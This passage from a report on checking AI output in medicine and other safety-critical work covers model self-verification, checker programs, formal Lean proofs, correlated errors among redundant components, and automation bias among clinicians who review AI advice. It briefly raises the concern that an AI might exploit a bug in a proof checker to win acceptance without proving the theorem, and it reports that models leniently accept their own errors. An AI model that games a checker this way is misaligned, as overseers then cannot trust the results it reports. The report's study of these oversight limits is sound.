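The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on five sets of medical image questions. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh session, judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers, a catch rate of 29%. At that rate, about 35 of the 50 errors in the worked example would go undetected.

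The models were also biased towards accepting their own mistakes. Jin and colleagues gave each of the six models the wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had produced them. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the models were and how easy the errors were to miss, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own.

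One possible explanation is that seeing the proposed answer sways the model. To test this, Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of the cases it had got wrong, it produced the same error or a compatible one. Voting over several answers would not remove errors this consistent. Five rounds of checking and revising also helped little, correcting at most 5.9% of the models' initially wrong answers on any of the five sets.

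Asking the model a narrower question worked better than having it re-solve the whole question. Suppose a model's first answer places a fracture on the left and its second places it on the right. In MirageCheck, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, the model then receives the image without either answer and reports only which side the break is on. The system withdraws its approval if that observation does not support the original answer. Compared with the best method that re-solved the whole question, MirageCheck lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points.

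The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. A preliminary version of the narrow check withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers that had passed the first check and 12.1% of the right ones. In the experiment, where more than half of the answers that had passed were wrong, it caught 2,809 errors and wrongly withdrew approval from 1,064 right answers. In the worked example, where 95% of answers are right, the same rates could withdraw approval from about 115 right answers to catch eight or nine wrong ones.

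The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than the six in this study, and their rates may be very different.

### Checks by programs

Programs that check a model's work don't share its reasoning habits, but someone has to write those programs. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a way for AI to assemble small sets of checking functions, which a model can use as tools. The functions in the first sets often tested whether an answer mentioned particular things. After a search for better sets, more of the functions tested whether the answer was self-consistent or logically sound.

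*VerifierBench* (2026) measured how well AI models write programs that check the work of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software. Across 4,993 test cases, some of the programs rejected every output, right or wrong. Such a program has a catch rate of 100% but is useless, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Programs can make mistakes even when comparing two mathematical answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested such programs and found that one rejected half of the correct answers in a category of 15,704 because of their formatting. In another test, 16.0% of wrong answers that were off by one were accepted.

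These comparison programs also need a right answer to compare with, which developers have while they are training or testing a model. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for instance, a second language model graded medical answers against an answer key. There is no answer key for a new patient, so a good score from such a checker is evidence about the model but can't serve as a check on her treatment.

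### Knowing when not to answer

A system can also avoid errors by declining to answer, but only if it can tell what it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test in which models face 3,000 open-ended factual questions and may decline any of them. The results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know.

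Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second in overall capability but reported that it guessed 59% of the time.

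The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. It must therefore have guessed at more than half of the questions it could not answer. Gemini 4 Argon got 48% right and about 2% wrong. Over 1,000 questions, Fable 5.2 would give about 310 more right answers and about 100 more wrong answers than Argon.

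Which model is safer depends on what happens when the system declines to answer. If a pharmacist can look up the answer, Argon's refusals take her some time but prevent most of the errors. If nobody is available, the other model's extra right answers may matter more than preventing those errors.

Developers can change the tendency to guess without changing much else. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed 51% of the time, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. An update can also undo some of the gain, as when the rate rose to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. The amount of reasoning matters too, since Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 4% of the time on its medium setting and 11% on high.

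The test covers recall of facts in fields including health and law, and a deployed system could look up many of these facts. It gives little indication of whether a model would detect that it had misread a patient's chart.

### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematicians can now check a proof without having to trust its author. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the basic rules of logic, nearly always by computer. People used to write these proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

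The Fermat proof and many other recent proofs are written in Lean, which checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. The kernel could itself contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the usual precaution of running the proof through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some mathematicians worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but he still built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

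On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checkers in different programming languages had also accepted the proof, one of them in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

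Nobody had to read the 17 million lines or trust the AI that wrote them, but people did have to make sure that the statement in Mathlib was the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted that statement. This step matters because a checker verifies only what somebody has formally stated. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept a proof that didn't establish the intended theorem.

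Sometimes the code proves something other than the result people care about. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena reports that for about 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that the work had "Lean code" might assume the main theorem had been checked.

Most clinical and operational tasks have no formal statement to check. Tan notes that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether an output meets a requirement, and this is often true of requirements like "this patient should stay on this medicine". Parts of the task are easier to state, so a program can check that the dose is below the maximum, that the medicine is on the permitted list and that the last blood test is recent enough.

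Such a program can still miss most severe errors. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found, so a program that caught every harmful recommendation but no omissions would catch fewer than 20% of the total. Such a program could also catch a missing test, but only if a guideline required the test and the patient's record showed that the guideline applied.

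## Redundancy and shared errors

An operator who doesn't trust a single check can add another check, a second model or a person. The addition is worthwhile only if it catches errors that the first check misses. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors will together miss 1% of them if their misses are independent, but 10% if they both miss the same errors.

### When two components miss the same hazard

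Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of hazards that two components miss. The probability that both miss the same hazard is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two components' misses. It is zero if a miss by one component doesn't change the probability that the other will miss too, positive if they tend to miss the same hazards, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of two events is the probability of both minus the product of their separate probabilities, and it equals ρ times the product of their standard deviations. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula to study how often two language models accept the same false statement.

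In Radpour's laboratory example, the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. The joint miss rate of 6% is correct only if ρ is zero. The square root is about 0.183, which gives these results for other values of ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Hazards both miss | Share of the researcher's misses that the AI catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 2.3% | 88% |
| 0 | 6% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 9.7% | 52% |
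| 0.4 | 13.3% | 33% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the pair misses more than twice as many hazards as Radpour calculated. At 0.76, the highest value these miss rates allow, the AI misses every hazard the researcher misses and some others.

Radpour's broader point still holds when ρ is 0.4, because the AI catches a third of the hazards that the researcher would have missed. The AI helps even more when the researcher is tired. In Radpour's example of a night shift, the researcher finds only half of the hazards. The pair then misses 15% if the misses are independent and 24% if ρ is 0.4, both far below the 50% that the researcher would miss alone. But nobody has measured ρ for this laboratory. Radpour expects it to be low because a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision, but concedes that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to the AI.

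Correlation between errors matters much more when the components are reliable. If each of two components misses one hazard in 1,000 and they fail independently, both miss the same hazard about once in a million. With a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, both miss it about once in 10,000, or about a hundred times as often.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have had a simple way of allowing for this since the 1970s. They divide a component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A share β, the beta factor, covers common-cause failures, which disable every copy of the component at once. The rest comes from causes that affect one copy at a time. For two pumps, either of which can do the job alone,

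P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

When Q is small, almost all of the risk comes from the second term, so adding identical pumps cannot reduce the probability of total failure below βQ.

In the four-channel reactor protection system described earlier, each channel misses 1% of emergencies. If the channels fail independently, the system misses about four emergencies in a million. With a beta factor of 10%, it misses about one in 1,000, roughly 250 times as many.

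Engineers estimate β from records of failures in similar equipment, and values between 1% and 10% are common. They can lower it by putting the copies in separate rooms, buying them from different manufacturers or having different crews maintain them. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy. More detailed versions allow a shared cause to disable only some of them, such as two copies out of four.

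For two equally reliable components that rarely fail, β and ρ are nearly equal. Each is roughly the chance that one component has failed, given that the other has. A hospital could estimate that chance for two AI systems by running both on cases with known answers and counting how many of one system's errors the other repeats. However, it would not have decades of failure records to draw on, and an update to either model could change the result. At very low failure rates, this test becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the low failure rates life-critical software requires.

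### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed using redundancy to protect against software mistakes as well as broken hardware. Several teams would each write their own version of a program from the same specification, the versions would run side by side, and the system would use the majority's output. This method, called N-version programming, should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

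In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a program they had good reason to trust.

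Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

The students made the same mistakes about the same difficult geometry. Copying between classmates cannot fully explain this, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved versions from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others remembered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

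A model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, use to analyse newer programs, explains how people who work separately can fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose that 90% of patients' records are easy and a reader gets 1% of them wrong, while the other 10% are hard and a reader gets 41% of them wrong. Each reader is wrong 5% of the time overall, so independence would predict that two readers are both wrong in 0.25% of cases. In fact, both are wrong in 1.7%, nearly seven times as many, and almost all of those cases are hard ones. In general,

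P(both) = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across cases

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Preventing the readers from talking to each other does nothing to reduce it.

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that a NASA study of 20 versions had also found dependent failures. According to Almeida and colleagues, a later experiment with better training and stable specifications had far fewer coincident failures, which partly supports the critics.

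The reply also contains a result that supporters of voting could have used. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three that voted failed on only about 40, a reduction of some 94%. But the versions' failure counts imply that the group would have failed on only about one input in a million if the versions had been independent. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

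### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Hiring several teams to write the same program was expensive, but AI has made it cheap to produce several versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a version that passed the 200 entry tests. The researchers then ran these 48 versions on a million inputs.

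Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group.

Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad version. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-version average. In a group of three, the other two versions nearly always outvoted it.

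Voting helped much less when many versions shared a mistake. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can cover them. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions making this mistake and the mistake producing a wrong output on 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the groups would contain at least two faulty versions and fail 419 times each, an average of 131 failures across all groups. No group failed more than 419 times.

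If a share q of all versions has the same bug, the chance that it wins a vote among three randomly chosen versions is about

3q² − 2q³

If 2% of versions share a bug, the faulty output wins about one vote in 800. If 18 out of 48 share it, the faulty output wins nearly a third of the votes, so voting is hardly better than picking one version at random. If more than half share it, voting is worse than picking at random.

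None of the 11 versions from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any input, so an operator who used only Codex would have done better than one who took a vote among randomly chosen agents. But all 48 versions had passed the same entry tests, so an operator could not have used those tests to identify the faulty ones. Voting offers some protection when an operator cannot tell in advance which component is faulty.

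*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* covers only one program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. On average, 88% of the individual programs passed every test for their problem. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. These gains were 43% and 44%, respectively, of what independent failures would have given.

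When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 0.27 of the possible gain. Using different models raised this figure the most, while changing the prompt made little difference. But no combination did better than the best model alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

Failures were also more alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed. This is bad for safety, because operators often add redundancy to handle unusual cases. Different symptoms can also come from the same fault. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used the same unsound shortcut.

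Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models, but not the strongest available, and left out problems that were very easy or very hard for AI. Their figure of 0.43 therefore can't be used to predict how a pair of today's leading models would perform in a hospital.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also often make the same mistakes when answering questions, which is much of the work that operators want to give them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In another set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random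 choice.

Kim and colleagues found that two models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for company and design. An operator who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may therefore get less benefit from using two models instead of one.

Two more accurate models can be a safer pair even if their errors are more correlated, because they may both be wrong less often. Suppose that two older models are each wrong in 20% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are wrong in 8.8% of cases, and each is right on 56% of the other's errors. If two newer models are each wrong in 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 3.1% of cases, although each is right on only 38% of the other's errors.

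Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in programming, where stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The two results may be compatible. Kim and colleagues counted how often models that were both wrong gave the same answer, while Nogueira and colleagues counted how often programs failed the same tests. Exam questions often include one especially plausible wrong option, which a good model may choose after ruling out the others. In programming, the stronger models seemed to avoid the simple mistakes that weaker models shared. It is unknown which pattern is more typical of clinical work.

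Some of the clearest evidence against relying on votes comes from law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, getting about 19 more questions wrong. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so their errors added up instead of cancelling out.

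This favours capability, at least for an operator who knows which model is best. The vote beat the average model, which scored about 0.75, but four models each did better than the vote. A vote among those four might have done better still, since the full vote also counted two models that scored below 0.6. Manrique and colleagues point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group has knowledge that voting fails to extract. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because each question had four options and 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

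Choosing models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors, although it is a common remedy. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read models' internal activity and judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both classifiers labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. This share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between same-family and different-family pairs. An operator can gain more by choosing an accurate second model than by choosing one from another family, because a less accurate model adds errors of its own.

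Adding a different kind of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared how material such as essays and chatbot replies was graded by ordinary language models and by Jev, a model that writes no text and only assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing the verdicts Jev was unsure of to a language model improved on the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may reflect habits of the human graders that nobody had explained to the models, but an operator who uses the human grade as the standard would still not catch them by adding another model.

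These results make it risky to treat agreement between models as evidence that an answer is right. Measuring shared errors normally requires a set of correct answers, but Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without one. They give both models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This method gives only a minimum count, because it misses cases where both models accept the same false statement and reject its opposite.

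### What makes components fail differently

Redundancy works best when it combines sources that tend to fail on different cases. Almeida and colleagues collected thousands of programs that people had written for three contest problems before AI coding tools became common, and had 14 models write programs for the same problems. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed the same test. On one problem, among programs that failed about once in 100,000 tests, pairs failed less often than single programs by a factor of 119 when both programs were AI-written, 212 when both were human-written, and 407 when one was AI-written and the other human-written.

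Littlewood and Miller's extension of Eckhardt and Lee's model shows why mixing methods can work. If two methods differ, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. In the patient records example, suppose the second reader also finds a tenth of the records hard, but none of the ones the first finds hard. Each reader is still wrong 5% of the time, but both are wrong in only 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. Almeida and colleagues found such negative correlation in some of their mixed pairs. On a large group of tests for one problem, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs by commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time.

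The contest problems were small. Today's programmers also use AI themselves, so their work may share more errors with the AI's. The scoring was generous too, because one right answer helps a real system only if the system can identify which answer is right.

Designers can seek such differences deliberately. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers look for ways components might fail together and change the design, rather than relying on chance to protect them from shared design faults. For a human-AI team, the most useful place to look is probably the information each member receives. Even two very different models will both miss a drug that is absent from the chart they share, but a pharmacist who asks the patient what she is taking might find it.

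Pairing systems that use different methods, such as a language model and an ordinary program, helps if different cases are hard for each. Rewording a question to the same model barely changes its method. The evidence for using different programming languages is mixed. Almeida and colleagues saw large gains on one problem from pairing AI-written programs in C++ and Java, but Nogueira and colleagues saw only small gains from mixing languages.

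Components can also share a specification, the statement of what they are supposed to do. If a hospital's protocol gives the wrong maximum dose, two excellent checkers that apply it will approve the same overdose. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which engineers wrote two separate specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically, which exposed mistakes before anyone began to program. They were less impressed by an experiment that used three specifications written by one person in different languages, because the same thinking lay behind all three.

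The system also has to do something sensible when its components disagree. Two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system had to work out which program was right, so an error could get through only if both programs made closely matching errors. This approach requires a safe state to fall back on, and it produces a false alarm whenever a single program is wrong. A prescription service can likewise hold back a renewal when two checks disagree, but withholding a medicine is not always safe.

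### The case against redundancy

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices make complicated systems more complicated, creating interactions that designers do not foresee and operators do not understand. The calculations so far leave this out, because they assume that adding a component does not change the rest of the system. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, for example, the builders added metal plates as an extra safety feature. In 1966 one of the plates came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. Knight and Leveson also warn in a footnote that the extra components in a redundant system can lower its overall reliability.

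The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument to people and organisations in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and a later paper on guarding nuclear sites. People may take less care when they believe somebody else will catch their mistakes. Managers may use the added margin of safety to work faster or take on harder tasks. Extra guards can even increase the danger, because each one might help a thief.

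In the laboratory example, the researcher's reduced vigilance can cancel the benefit of adding the AI. Suppose the researcher begins to rely on the AI and now finds 60% of hazards instead of 80%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 12%, still well below the 20% the researcher used to miss alone. But if the correlation is 0.4, the pair misses 21%, and the laboratory is slightly less safe than it was before it bought the AI.

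Defenders of redundancy point to organisations that depend on it and rarely have serious accidents. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, and concluded that overlapping duties made these operations safer when people actively watched one another's work. Airliners also rely on duplicate engines, computers and pilots, and have become extremely safe. These records show that the harms of redundancy are avoidable, but they do not refute Perrow and Sagan, because these organisations are unusual in many other ways, including their training and the attention they give to small failures.

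Perrow's objection is strongest when a safety device can interfere with the thing it protects, as the plates did at Fermi 1. An AI checker that can edit a patient's record may introduce errors, while one that can only read the record and raise an alarm has fewer ways to do damage. Sagan's objection concerns behaviour that a hospital can measure by comparing how many errors its physicians catch before and after they start working with an AI. The hospital can then count any decline as a drawback of the second check.

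## When a person reviews the AI's output

The usual safeguard on an AI system is a person who approves its output before it takes effect. If a physician reads the system's draft of a prescription renewal before forming her own answer, she is more likely to make the same mistakes as the system. Her errors are then not statistically independent of the system's, even though she did not write the draft, and multiplying their two miss rates makes the team look safer than it is.

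### How the answer affects the reviewer

Suppose an AI system recommends renewing a diabetes drug for a patient whose latest blood test shows failing kidneys, which makes the drug dangerous. A physician who reads the recommendation first looks for a reason to object. She may check the dose and the allergies, find nothing wrong and approve the renewal without opening the blood test. If she starts with the chart instead, she has to ask whether the drug still suits the patient, and kidney function is one of the first things she will look at.

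Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem that the machine did not report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), with 80 students on a simulated flying task. The students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

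### The dependence formulas of nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers met this problem when one operator checked another's work. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which grades the dependence between two people's errors at five levels. If a checker working alone would miss a fraction N of errors, the formulas below give the fraction she misses after a colleague has made the error. The last column applies them to the earlier example of a model that is wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases.

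| Dependence | Miss rate after a colleague's error | If N = 1% | If N = 10% | Errors left out of 200, if N = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 1% | 10% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 15% | 12 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 23% | 30 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50% | 55% | 101 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | 200 |

All five formulas have the form w + (1 − w)N. The checker repeats the colleague's error in a share w of cases and performs as she would alone in the rest. The share is 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate and 1/2 at high. If both people have the same error rate, w equals the correlation ρ in the joint-failure formula.

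At high dependence, replacing a mediocre checker (N = 10%) with an excellent one (N = 1%) lowers the miss rate only from 55% to about 50%. Reducing the dependence from high to low would help far more. The better model in the earlier example is wrong in 0.5% of cases, so it leaves 50 errors if nobody checks its output. The weaker model with an excellent reviewer leaves fewer errors than that when dependence is moderate, but many more when dependence is high.

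These numbers are less exact than they look. Swain and Guttmann set the levels by expert judgement, so that a very reliable checker would miss about 5%, 15% or 50% of a colleague's errors. Herberger and Boring of Idaho National Laboratory object that the levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) begins to revise the formulas with measurements.

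Swain and Guttmann intended the formulas for control-room crews, so applying them to a person who checks an AI also extends them beyond their original use. The flying experiment gives a rough idea of the level of dependence. With N at 3%, THERP predicts that a person will miss 17% of events at moderate dependence and about 52% at high dependence. The students missed 41%, which is between the two.

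### When nurses check each other's medicines

Hospitals have long experience of this kind of review, because many require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. In more than nine out of ten checks, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the second nurse, such as the dose the first had worked out.

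These "primed" checks did not reduce errors compared with a single nurse working alone, and each double check took more than six minutes. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. Perhaps people check more carefully when they choose to, but the nurses may also have chosen different kinds of doses.

A check by a second nurse can help in some conditions. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues put 43 pairs of nurses through a simulation with planted mistakes. Nurses assigned to double-check caught a wrong vial every time, compared with 54% of the time for a single check. They caught a wrong weight-based dose 33% of the time, compared with 9%. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but has to repeat the calculation to find a wrong dose. Most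 of what a physician reviews in an AI's output is more like the dose, because checking it means redoing some of the work.

### The Ohio State experiment

Morey, Rayo and Woods of Ohio State University ran one of the largest experiments on reviewing AI predictions, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten real cases from intensive care and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant more concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and less for those who were not.

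Every case came with a chart of vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Participants saw the cases under four conditions. In one, they had only the chart. In another, the AI also predicted, as a percentage, how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In a third, the AI marked the data relevant to the patient's condition but gave no prediction. In the last, it did both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) summarises the results. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The study measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases, so a loss of 100% means that they could no longer tell the two apart. A loss above 100% means that they were more worried about the patients who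 were not emergencies than about those who were.

The AI performed poorly on some cases that the nurses found easy on their own. Its misleading predictions led the nurses to misjudge these patients too, so a hospital could not count on them to correct the AI in the cases where the team most needed it. Follow-up analysis suggested that the nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness or a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI.

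The marks on the data were a form of explanation and gave participants a chance to notice that the evidence did not support the prediction, but adding them to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". Marks without a prediction helped or harmed in the same way as the predictions, but less strongly.

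Other research on explanations is just as discouraging. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations changed clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

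The Ohio State results are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in a hospital, because most of the participants were undergraduates and the researchers chose cases to cover the range from very good to very bad predictions. A hospital that measured only average performance could miss these failures. If the AI improved nurses' performance by 60% in four cases out of five and worsened it by 110% in the fifth, their average would still rise by 26%. The researchers therefore want hospitals to test people and AI together, and to report results separately for cases where the AI is right, mediocre and wrong.

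### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Biased AI advice can also mislead qualified doctors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Images showing which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on recovered only about two points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance.

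Training does not seem to stop reviewers from being misled by an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six cases with advice from a chatbot. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. The group given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the planted errors caused all of the difference, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by an average of about 28 points.

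The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether those doctors would have done better alone. They might have found the same cases hard without any advice.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of grades were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. They also note that clinicians accept wrong advice less often than right advice.

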